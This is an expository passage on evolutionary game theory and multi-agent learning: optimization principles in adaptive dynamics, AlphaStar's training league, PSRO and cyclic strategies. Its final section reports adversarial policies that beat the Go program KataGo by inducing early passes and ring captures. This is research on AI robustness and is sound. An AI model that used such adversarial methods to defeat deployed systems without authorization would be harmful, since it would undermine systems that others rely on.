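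Relatedness, the apparent explanation, doesn't fit the numbers well. Even the 1% transfer contained about 100,000 cells. In a random sample of that size, a cheat that makes up 10% of the population will still make up 10%, give or take a tenth of a percentage point, so the transfer can't have separated cheats from cooperators. In Kalathera and colleagues' simulation, the size of the transfer made no difference. The results depended on how much cooperating reduced a cell's fitness and how freely the cells shared what they released during germination. The clones from the 15% population also outcompeted their ancestor over the whole life cycle, while those from the 1% population only matched it. The 15% clones were better at germinating and mostly better at killing prey, so cheating doesn't explain all of their success.

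A cheat's success can depend as much on food supply as on the strains around it. Schaal and colleagues grew a cooperator and two cheats on either rich or poor food, then starved each cheat in a mixture with the cooperator, with the cheat making up 10%. If one or both strains had grown on poor food, the cheat's advantage usually shrank or vanished. Fiegna and Velicer had grown their mixtures in rich broth, so the population crashes they saw may exaggerate the damage cheats can do in soil, where food is often scarce.

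Cooperators can also evolve defences. In an experiment described in *MyxoEE-5*, four populations of cooperators evolved alongside a cheat for 20 cycles. The researchers killed and reintroduced the cheat each cycle, so only the cooperators could evolve. The cooperators initially lost to the cheat but evolved to beat it, and they could also suppress other cheats they had never met. When the researchers mixed the evolved cooperators with the cheat and their ancestor, the ancestor benefited too.

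Biologists call this policing, but they don't know how it works. *The Limits of Our Explanation* mentions a suspected inhibitory substance and compares the case to *Pseudomonas*, in which cooperators supposedly poison cheats with cyanide. But *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide* (Smith, Cozart and colleagues, 2019) had already found that the cheats tolerated cyanide as well as the cooperators did. The *M. xanthus* police made fewer spores than before without a cheat present, and they had evolved the ability to cheat on their own ancestor, so they were not simply better cooperators.

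## Competition for one resource or several: when an optimization principle exists

Selection does maximize something when competitors affect each other only by using up a single food that they all need. Microbiologists study this kind of competition in a chemostat, a stirred vessel with a steady inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow that carries some of the microbes away. Suppose a type of microbe grows at the rate

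$$\frac{mR}{R+k} - d$$

where $R$ is the concentration of food in the vessel, $m$ is the highest possible birth rate, $k$ is the food concentration at which births reach half that rate, and $d$ is the rate at which microbes die or wash out. A population on its own eats the food down until its growth rate is zero. That happens at the break-even level

$$R^* = \frac{kd}{m-d}$$

Compare a frugal type, with $m=1$ and $k=1$, and a fast type, with $m=2$ and $k=3$. Both have $d=0.2$.

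| Food concentration | Growth rate of frugal type | Growth rate of fast type |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| 0.33 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |

If both types start in a vessel full of food, the fast type takes an early lead. But it can't live on less than 0.33, and it dies out because the frugal type keeps growing until only 0.25 is left. Any later mutant with a lower break-even level would displace the frugal type in the same way, so selection keeps lowering the food concentration. Diekmann (2004), in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, calls the end result "the worst of all possible environments". It is the worst in that no available type could live on less food.

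Which type is best still depends on outside conditions. If $d$ is above 0.5, the fast type has the lower break-even level and wins. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports an experiment with two algae that need silicate. From how each alga's growth depended on silicate, the model correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above. At 20°C their silicate needs did not differ significantly, but *Synedra* won from every starting mix.

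### Invasion fitness and the theorem

To find the winner, it was enough to check whether a few individuals of one type could multiply in the conditions created by the other. Invasion fitness is the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment set by the established types, and $s_X(Y)$ is the invasion fitness of type $Y$ where type $X$ is established. An established population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so $s_X(X)=0$. A mutant with positive invasion fitness can still die out by chance while rare, but one with zero or negative invasion fitness cannot invade a very large population.

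Adaptive dynamics is a theory that predicts long-term evolution from invasion fitness. It usually assumes that offspring are copies of a single parent, that mutations are small, and that they are rare enough for the population to settle before the next mutant arrives. Evolution is then mostly a series of replacements, in which a successful mutant becomes the established type that the next mutant has to invade.

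Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, asked when such a series moves up a fixed scale. They define an optimization principle as a function of traits that evolution maximizes under every constraint on which traits are possible. Without the words "every constraint", the definition would be empty because, as Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, one could work out the evolutionarily stable strategies first and then pick any function that peaks there. A pessimization principle is a function of the environment, such as the food concentration in the chemostat, that evolution minimizes under every constraint.

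Let $\rho(X,E)$ be the growth rate of type $X$ in environment $E$, which includes the other organisms. Metz and colleagues proved that an optimization principle exists if and only if there are functions $\psi$ of the traits and $\phi$ of the environment such that

$$\operatorname{sign}\rho(X,E) = \operatorname{sign}\left[\psi(X)+\phi(E)\right]$$

in every environment that the types themselves can produce. Then $\psi$ is an optimization principle and $\phi$ a pessimization principle, so neither kind exists without the other. The chemostat's growth rate has this form, because it equals

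$$\frac{m-d}{R+k}\,(R-R^*)$$

The fraction is positive for any type that can survive at all, so the sign depends only on whether there is more food than the type needs to maintain its numbers. Here $\phi$ is $R$ and $\psi$ is $-R^*$.

The theorem requires the environment to act through a single number, and a higher number must never turn growth into decline for any type. This is enough because each established type brings the number down to its own break-even level, so a mutant can grow exactly when its break-even level is lower. The converse also holds. If an optimization principle $\psi$ exists, it must correctly predict the winner even when a constraint leaves only two possible types. Since this is true for every pair, $\psi$ alone determines who can invade whom. We can therefore assign the number $-\psi(X)$ to the environment created by $X$, and these numbers rank the environments from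 better to worse for every type.

Describing the environment by a single number does not guarantee an optimization principle if values that are better for one type are worse for another. Suppose three microbes, A, B and C, leave their surroundings at acidity levels 1, 2 and 3. If A can grow at level 3 but not at 2, B at 1 but not at 3, and C at 2 but not at 1, then B can invade A, C can invade B, and A can invade C.

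An optimization principle doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the population. Diekmann gives the example of cannibals that attack each other at rate $k$ and produce $1-\varepsilon$ offspring for each victim. Without cannibalism the population would grow at rate $r$. With it, the density settles at $r/(\varepsilon k)$, and a mutant that attacks at rate $k'$ has invasion fitness

$$\frac{r(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{k'}{k}-1\right)$$

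Greater cannibalism always spreads, and each doubling of $k$ halves the population. (Diekmann offers reasons to doubt that this would go on forever. Cannibals might eat their own young, or become worse at catching other prey.)

### A test based on who can invade whom

It can be hard to find $\psi$ and $\phi$, or to be sure that they don't exist. Gyllenberg and Service (2012), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle*, gave an equivalent test that uses only the signs of invasion fitnesses. Given mild technical conditions, such as invasion fitness changing continuously with the traits, an optimization principle exists if and only if the following hold for all types:

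$$s_X(Y)>0 \iff s_Y(X)<0$$

$$s_X(Y)\ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_Y(Z)\ge 0 \implies s_X(Z)\ge 0$$

(A misprint in *Frequency dependence 3.0* makes the conclusion of the second condition repeat one of its premises.)

The conditions rule out three situations:

- Mutual invasion, in which each of two types can invade the other. Hawks and doves do this, so the hawk–dove game has no optimization principle, although it does have a potential function.
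- Mutual exclusion, in which each type keeps the other out. Diekmann compares this to driving on the left or the right, where the better side is whichever one everybody else uses.
- Cycles, as in rock–paper–scissors.

If none of these occurs, even in borderline cases where an invasion fitness is zero, one can rank all the types from worst to best, with ties allowed. A single counterexample rules out an optimization principle.

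The wheat field passes the test, since tall plants can invade short ones and short plants can't invade tall ones. Height is therefore an optimization principle there, even though selection for it lowers the seed count. Passing the test means that types can be ranked consistently, but the ranking might reflect how well they cope with damage they cause themselves.

### When selection maximizes growth rate or lifetime offspring

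Ecologists often assume that selection maximizes either a population's growth rate, $r$, or the average number of offspring over a lifetime, $R_0$. They sometimes add that $R_0$ must equal 1 in a stable population, which makes it sound as if selection maximizes a constant. Metz and colleagues resolve this by specifying the environment in which $R_0$ is measured. An established type has an $R_0$ of 1 in the crowded environment it creates. If selection maximizes $R_0$, it maximizes its value in some fixed environment, such as one without crowding.

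For $r$, this works if crowding adds the same death rate to every individual, whatever its type or age. A type's growth rate is then its uncrowded growth rate minus that death rate, so the ranking of types never changes. More generally, selection simply maximizes $r$ if and only if

$$r(X,E)=\alpha\left(r(X,E_0),E\right)$$

where $E_0$ is any fixed environment and $\alpha$ increases with its first argument. In other words, $r$ has to rank the types in the same order in every environment. The chemostat fails this requirement, because the fast type grows faster at a food concentration of 10 and the frugal type at 0.33. The condition for $R_0$ is analogous. It holds if crowding multiplies every type's $R_0$ by the same factor, for example because crowding affects one stage of life and the evolving trait affects another.

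Metz and colleagues also study an animal that matures at age $T$ and then produces $T-1$ offspring a year, so maturing later makes it more fertile. If juveniles and adults both die at a rate of 0.25 a year without crowding, the equations give three different ages at maturity, depending on how crowding acts.

| Effect of crowding | What selection maximizes | Resulting age at maturity |
|---|---|---|
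| Extra deaths at all ages | Uncrowded $r$ | 3.1 years |
| Fewer births | Uncrowded $R_0$ | 5 years |
| Extra deaths among juveniles only | The juvenile death rate at which a type just replaces itself | 2.4 years |

In each row, selection favours the type that can withstand the most crowding, but which type that is depends on how crowding affects the animals. Even a biologist who knew everything about the animal's physiology couldn't predict the age without knowing what limits its numbers.

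The form of crowding also affects how the age at maturity varies with adult mortality. In *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) compare six forms and find that animals with higher adult mortality may mature later, earlier or at the same age, depending on the form. They also find that cases with the same optimization principle can show different patterns, and conclude that having such a principle is technically helpful but in general has no further biological relevance.

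### Two foods and a fitness minimum

With a second food, the environment can no longer always be summed up in one number. Suppose each consumer spends a share $x$ of its effort on food 1 and the rest on food 2, and that specializing pays, because doubling the effort spent on a food quadruples the intake. Let the consumer's growth rate be

$$x^2R_1+(1-x)^2R_2-0.1$$

Each food would settle at a concentration of 1 if nobody ate it. With $N$ consumers, food 1 settles at $R_1=1/(1+x^2N)$ and food 2 at $R_2=1/(1+(1-x)^2N)$. The next table shows the invasion fitness of several mutants in two populations.

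| Mutant's effort on food 1 | Invasion fitness where residents spend 0.6 | Invasion fitness where residents spend 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.027 | +0.004 |
| 0.5 | +0.009 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.004 |
| 0.7 | −0.0004 | +0.016 |

Residents that devote 0.6 of their effort to food 1 eat it down to 0.15 and leave food 2 at 0.29. Mutants that devote slightly more effort to food 2 do better, so the population evolves toward an even split. By symmetry, the same happens to a population that starts at 0.4. With small mutations, any population that starts between about 0.15 and 0.85 evolves toward 0.5.

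At 0.5, both foods are at 0.2 and every mutant is fitter than the residents, whichever food it favours, so the population has evolved to a point where its own type has the lowest fitness. Each successful mutant along the way was fitter than the residents it replaced, but each replacement also changed the food supply and therefore the fitness of every other type.

The population now splits. Consumers at 0.4 and 0.6 can each invade a population of the other, so they coexist, and together they keep both foods at about 0.19. A mutant at 0.7 can then grow at a rate of 0.012, while one at 0.5 declines at 0.004. The two lineages keep moving apart until each eats only one food, a split biologists call evolutionary branching. Here it raises the total number of consumers from 16 to 18. This fits what Rohr and Loeuille (2022) expect, that competition relaxes and abundance can rise when types come to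 use different resources. Both foods end up at 0.1, too little to sustain a consumer that divides its effort evenly.

Diekmann gives a general criterion for branching. Let $c_{22}$ be the second derivative of $s_x(y)$ with respect to the mutant's trait $y$, and $c_{11}$ the second derivative with respect to the residents' trait $x$, both at a point where selection has no preferred direction. If $c_{22}$ is positive, the residents there are at a fitness minimum. If $c_{11}$ is greater than $c_{22}$, nearby populations evolve toward that point. Branching therefore requires

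$$c_{11}>c_{22}>0$$

In the example, $c_{11}$ is 1.76 and $c_{22}$ is 0.8. When an optimization principle exists, $c_{11}=-c_{22}$, so they can't both be positive and branching is impossible. A fitness minimum then repels the population, as the bottom of a valley does on a fixed landscape.

The model assumes that consumers breed true. If they reproduced sexually, matings between the two lineages could keep producing intermediates, and the population might not split unless individuals mostly mated with their own kind.

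### How common is the favourable case?

Theorists who work on this problem agree that optimization principles are rare. Gyllenberg and colleagues call them exceptions rather than the rule, and *Frequency dependence 3.0* describes them as "exceedingly rare" in realistic models. Rueffler, Metz and Van Dooren (2012), in *What life cycle graphs can tell about the evolution of life histories*, write that most forms of population regulation rule them out. They discuss a model of a plant that can invest in seeds or offshoots. If crowding harms only seed production and seedling survival, and depends only on the total number of plants, selection maximizes that total. If crowding also harmed offshoots, and that harm depended on a different measure of density, both measures would matter and there might be no optimization principle.

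Small changes in a model can eliminate its optimization principle. Epidemiologists long held that selection maximizes a parasite's $R_0$, the number of new infections that one infected host causes in an otherwise healthy population. Gyllenberg and colleagues test this in four models in which a parasite kills its hosts and crowding limits the hosts' numbers.

| Effect of crowding on hosts | What selection on the parasite maximizes |
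|---|---|
| Fewer births | $R_0$ |
| More deaths, in proportion to the number of healthy hosts | A different quantity |
| More deaths, in proportion to the square of that number | Nothing |
| More deaths, in proportion to the number of all hosts | Nothing |

In the third model, extra healthy hosts help the parasite up to a point by giving it more hosts to infect. Beyond that point they harm it, because infected hosts die sooner. In the fourth model, the numbers of healthy and infected hosts affect the parasite separately.

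The claim that optimization principles are rare rests on how special the mathematical conditions are, not on a survey of nature. Rohr and Loeuille note that it is still unclear which biological situations meet those conditions. Published models do not show how common such situations are either, because theorists tend to choose assumptions that keep the mathematics simple. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026), for instance, assumes that a species that can invade another also replaces it, while acknowledging that excluding coexistence is somewhat restrictive biologically.

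The theorem gives conditions of the kind Birch wants biologists to test for. To apply it, a biologist has to find out what limits the population and whether that factor affects every type in the same direction.

Optimization can also work as an approximation. *Frequency dependence 3.0* considers invasion fitnesses whose values, slopes and curvatures are close to those of invasion fitnesses with an optimization principle. If they are close enough and the approximate principle is well behaved, a population evolves to a point near one of the principle's peaks, though types may coexist temporarily. The result does not establish how close the fitnesses must be in a given species, and there is no general recipe for finding the approximate principle. It also can't apply to the consumers with two foods, because they split permanently.

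Gyllenberg and colleagues explain the success of optimization in field studies differently. An evolutionarily stable strategy has the highest invasion fitness in the environment it creates. A biologist who measures that environment can therefore treat it as fixed and calculate which trait does best there, whether or not an optimization principle exists. If both foods are at 0.1, for example, the calculation correctly predicts specialists. But the calculation can't predict the food levels, so the biologist has to measure them first. The method is therefore a poor guide to how a fish stock will evolve under a new fishing policy, because the evolving fish will change the environment again.

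## StarCraft and training against a population of opponents

A program that learns a game by playing against itself changes its own environment as it learns, much as an evolving fish stock does. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. The program is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In a puzzle, a given behaviour always earns the same reward on average, but in a contest the reward also depends on the opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, which helps because a program that wins nearly every game gets almost no information about how to improve.

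### Beating the previous version

Self-play relies on the assumption that if a program beats its predecessor, it also beats all earlier versions, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) make explicit in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. This is false in rock–paper–scissors, where a program that always switches to the best reply to its current move returns to its first move after three switches.

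Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, replies to the whole history instead, giving every earlier version equal weight. Suppose the program starts with rock and switches moves whenever two replies are equally good. It plays rock once, paper twice, and then each move three times in a row. After 18 rounds, the history contains seven rocks, five papers and six scissors. The best reply to a random draw from this history gains only 1/18 of a point per game, and after $n$ rounds it gains $1/n$.

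This gain is the mixture's exploitability, or how much an opponent can win by playing the best reply to it. The mixture keeps getting harder to exploit, but the newest version does not, since in round 18 it plays rock and loses to paper every time.

### The AlphaStar league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Strategies can form cycles. An early attack typically beats a player who has spent everything on economic growth, growth beats cautious defence, and defence beats the early attack.

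DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's top human league in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They then trained 12 copies by reinforcement learning in a training league and regularly saved frozen versions as future opponents. After 44 days the training league had almost 900 players.

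| Type of agent | Number | Main opponents | Return to the imitation-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one for each of the game's "races" | Current main agents (35% of games) and past players from the whole league | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions as easier practice | After each save |
| League exploiter | 6 | Past players from the whole league | 25% chance after each save |

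A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither has to play well in general. An exploiter that wins by a trick is useful because the main agents then have to learn to counter the trick.

They can do so only if they meet the trick often enough. If $p$ is an agent's chance of beating a past player, the league selects that player with probability proportional to $(1-p)^k$, where a larger $k$ puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose a main agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 past players and loses every game to the hundredth. With uniform selection, it would meet the hundredth player in only 1% of its games and could keep a high average win rate without learning to beat that player. With $k = 2$, it meets that player in about half of its games.

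AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players with all three races, while the version trained by imitation ranked above 84%. AlphaStar played on anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't directly measure how vulnerable it would be to people who played it repeatedly.

They also counted rock–paper–scissors cycles among the saved players, in which each player had a win rate of at least 70% against the next. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of this difference arises because most players were exploiters. But if a quarter of the players were main agents, about one in 9,000 trios of main agents formed a cycle, compared with one in 40 of the other trios. Unlike the exploiters, the main agents thus mostly improved without going in cycles.

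### Which parts of the league mattered

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately, on one map with one race. In the first test, they used only main agents and varied the opponents. They measured an agent's strength by its Elo rating, as in chess, against a fixed set of test players, and its forgetting by its lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
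|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent that was nearly as strong as the best one against the test players but lost more than half its games against one of its own earlier versions, a weakness that a rating alone would not have shown. Training against all past versions equally prevented most of the forgetting but wasted many games on opponents the agent already beat.

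Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. Human data made a much larger difference. Without it, reinforcement learning reached a rating of only 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone. League training also kept using human data, penalizing the final agents for straying from human play and rewarding them for following human build orders. AlphaStar's success is therefore only partly evidence for training against a population.

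The exploiters probably left some weaknesses undiscovered. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives exploiters specific goals and reports that they become much better at finding weaknesses. The search also takes a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source project that built a smaller league, could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

### When there is no best program

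Balduzzi and colleagues split any symmetric two-player zero-sum game into a transitive part, in which each program has a rating and the program with the higher rating wins, and a cyclic part, in which every program's wins and losses cancel out. Suppose program A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and A and C are even. If a program's advantage is its win rate minus 50%, A's advantages over A, B and C are 0, 0.3 and 0, so its rating is their average, 0.1. B's rating is 0 and C's is −0.1. The differences between ratings are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C. Subtracting them from the actual advantages leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 0.2 each.

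The ratings depend on which programs are in the pool. Adding a second copy of C gives A and B the same rating, although no program has changed. A Nash equilibrium doesn't have this problem. A doesn't have a losing record against any program, so always choosing A is an equilibrium with or without the copy.

Balduzzi and colleagues therefore score whole populations instead of single programs. They match a program drawn at random from one population against one drawn from the other, using the proportions that are best for each side, and the score is the average result. Adding a program to a population can't lower its score, because the new program can always be drawn with probability zero. But a higher score doesn't mean that any one program has become better against every opponent.

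Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, builds such a population. As *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes it, each round has three steps:

1. Record how every program in the pool does against every opponent, and calculate a mixture of them, usually a Nash equilibrium.
2. Train a new program to do as well as possible against that mixture.
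3. Add the new program to the pool.

In rock–paper–scissors, a pool that starts with rock adds paper. Paper is the equilibrium between those two, so the pool adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three is an even mix, which no move beats, so the search ends. Plain self-play would find the same three moves but discard each one when it found the next.

The result depends on whether step 2 finds a good reply. If training failed to find scissors, the pool would stop at paper and appear complete. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a seemingly inferior program may belong to a cycle whose other members are not yet in the pool.

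They also propose a variant that trains each program in the equilibrium mixture only against those it beats or ties with, because training rock to do better against paper, for example, would make it more like scissors, and the population would lose variety. They tested the methods on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. With equal computing budgets, the variant produced the strongest population, and the final version from self-play was the weakest. But when they kept every version from self-play, that population slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO, so much of self-play's disadvantage in this game came from discarding old versions.

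### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle. It is narrow at the top because few strategies are excellent, and narrow at the bottom because it is also hard to lose to everyone. This shape helps because if cycles were equally large at every level of skill, a population might never be big enough to deal with them.

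Some games provably contain enormous cycles of strategies. Suppose each strategy uses its opening moves to encode an identification number, and the two players then follow a prearranged list of who should win. Any pattern of wins and losses is possible if the players can exchange their numbers while either can still win. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would play this way, however, and the proof doesn't show where cycles occur among the strategies that people or programs use.

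Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 programs per game, mostly by varying how far ahead each program searched and the random choices it made. They found the equilibrium mixture, set the programs in it aside as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. In nine games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II, the middle layers were the largest. In Colonel Blotto, by contrast, the layers kept growing toward the top.

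They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. At each step, they replaced the oldest program with the weakest available one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size, which varied by game, nearly always reached the best programs. In the disc game, no size was enough. This also suggests why imitation helped AlphaStar so much, since a program that starts near the narrow end faces fewer cycles.

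The sampling may have favoured this result, because varying the depth of search ensures that the sampled programs range in skill. For StarCraft II, the programs came from AlphaStar's own training. *JiangJun* (2023) provides a partly independent check. It uses over 10,000 online games of Chinese chess and finds the most cycles among players who win 40–60% of the time. Some of that pattern follows from arithmetic, because a player who beats 95% of the others can form a cycle only with one of the 5% who beat it, so it can be in at most about a fifth as many cycles as a player who beats half. Finding few cycles among the strongest sampled programs also doesn't rule out an unsampled program that beats them, as people later found with Go programs that had seemed unbeatable.

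### Fixed scores and moving opponents

The name "population-based training" covers two processes. In the version DeepMind introduced in 2017, many networks train in parallel, and copies of the better ones periodically replace the worse ones, with small changes to settings such as the learning rate. If all the networks work on the same fixed task, none affects another's score. This is selection with constant fitness, and apart from measurement noise, the best score keeps rising.

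In a league, networks are tested against each other, so a network's score can rise because its opponents got worse. DeepMind's earlier agents for the video game Capture the Flag competed against each other while selection adjusted their internal rewards.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) studies the problem with two populations, such as cats that chase mice and mice that flee. A cat that catches every mouse may be excellent or may have met only slow mice, so the cat with the highest score isn't necessarily the best. Anne, Turati and colleagues have all candidates play the same opponents in a tournament. They then choose training opponents that produce different rankings of the other side, reasoning that these pose different challenges. In three simulated contests, this produced better and more varied strategies than choosing opponents by their behaviour alone.

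### From the replicator equation to neural networks

Some results about the replicator equation also hold for learning programs. In rock–paper–scissors with separate generations, the population drifts outward from the even mix. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, finds the same drift when two players adjust their move probabilities by gradient ascent, repeatedly making the small change that most improves their payoff. After 5,000 steps, their combined exploitability was 1.999 out of a possible 2, so each was playing almost entirely one move.

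Time averages are harder to transfer to neural networks. Averaging the strategies "always rock" and "always scissors" gives a strategy that plays each half the time, but averaging the weights of two networks that play them may not. A designer who doesn't want to keep every old version can train another network to imitate the mixture. The convergence theorem for fictitious play also requires replies that get ever closer to the best one, but Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) note in *DiffFP* that limited training time fills populations with undertrained programs.

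The replicator equation does not model forgetting. When paper displaces rock, rock's share falls, but the remaining rock players are as good at playing rock as before. A neural network uses the same weights for many tactics, so learning a new tactic can make it worse at an old one. This may be why AlphaStar's self-play agent lost to earlier versions of itself, although cycles among strategies could also cause such losses.

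Savcı tests a remedy for cycling that penalizes a program for moving away from a reference strategy. R-NaD, the method behind a strong program for the board game Stratego, uses a saved copy of the program as the reference and replaces it at intervals. GARIP uses a running average of the program's own past. Near an equilibrium in a simple game, the penalty makes each turn of the cycle slightly smaller, so the path spirals inward. To test the approach on neural networks, Savcı froze each trained program and trained a new opponent to beat it.

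| Game | New opponent's win rate against plain self-play | Against GARIP | Against R-NaD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Othello | 94% | 55% | 67% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 43% | 52% |
| Hex | 93% | 92% | 89% |

In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and beat GARIP directly, 59% to 40%. Its exploitability fell steadily during training, and Savcı concludes that the remedy helps only where self-play cycles. That fits the theory, but the evidence is thin, because Animal Shogi is the only one of the six settings tested without cycling. Savcı also infers cycling in the board games from exploitability that stays high, which could instead mean that the program isn't learning much. Savcı gives that second explanation for Hex, where all the methods failed.

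A reference can also be too old. In another game, R-NaD never collapsed into an easily exploited strategy when it replaced its saved copy every 100 updates, but it collapsed in 55% of runs when it replaced the copy every 800. GARIP failed in the same way when its average changed too slowly. At their best settings, the two methods performed about equally well.

### Programs that fight in Core War

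In Core War, a programming game from 1984, short programs called warriors run in the same simulated memory, each written to crash the others and be the last one running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify warriors, and selected those that survived longest and eliminated their opponents. The title refers to a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

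Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists could beat or tie 96% of the human-written warriors, but the average specialist could beat or tie only 28%. They then ran a sequence of rounds in which each new warrior had to defeat the winners of earlier rounds, which no longer changed. They ran this sequence 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the winners against human-written warriors not used in training.

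Later winners did better against these outsiders, even in runs where each had trained against only the previous winner. Cycles therefore don't rule out progress, and some Core War skills evidently work against many opponents. Training against up to ten past winners instead of one still helped, reducing the number of three-way cycles by 77%.

Winners from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat, though their code remained as varied as before. Within a run, some slowing is built into the method, because a tenth opponent changes the contest less than a second one does, but that doesn't explain why separate runs converge. Kumar and colleagues suspect that they all move toward a single general-purpose way of fighting. However, the convergence is weak and shows up only when they combine many runs.

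## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

Go looks ideal for self-play because both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and a fixed rule decides who wins. The players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling its last liberty, meaning the last empty point next to it.

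KataGo is a strong open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Wu describes its training in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then tries those moves and the likely replies, which produces better moves than the network alone. KataGo plays against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to predict what the search found. According to KataGo's site, volunteers' computers have played over 106 million such games in the public training run since 2020, and the newest network also has the highest rating.

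### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program against fixed versions of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it used the network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. The adversary started with random weights and first played an early version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more.

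The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost every game.

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a different adversary, which wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it, then surrounds the resulting ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

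This adversary also beat KataGo without the patch. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With more than about 128 visits, this version of KataGo is stronger than any human.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

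The adversary used only 600 visits, and its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's. More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion visits.

### A cycle of three players

The adversary is bad at Go. One of Wang's co-authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. In over 2,300 games on a public Go server, the adversary also ranked as a novice. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock–paper–scissors. The adversary predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, since the adversary also did poorly against some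 other versions of KataGo.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest KataGo-based player on the server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board at the start. A human professional given that advantage would beat practically anyone.

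For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving two handicap stones in each game, as 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game by playing safely for territory. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play, while Pelrine could give away nine stones and still win. The versions and time limits differed, so the two results are not exactly comparable.

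### Rating and exploitability

Elo ratings predict the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Based on those games alone, it would rank more than 1,200 points above the best human player. But it also loses to novices, and no single rating can account for both results.

KataGo's official ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. According to the KataGo site, this may inflate the ratings slightly, and the games use a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". But variety doesn't help if all the networks share a weakness. Even adding the adversary to the pool would make little difference. If a network's score were its average win rate against the 958 networks in the public run, one more opponent that always beat it would lower the score by at most about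 0.1 percentage points.

Exploitability depends on the worst opponent instead of the average one. Let $u(A,B)$ be the average payoff to $A$ against $B$, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, when each plays each colour half the time. Then

$$\text{exploitability of } B = \max_A\, u(A,B)$$

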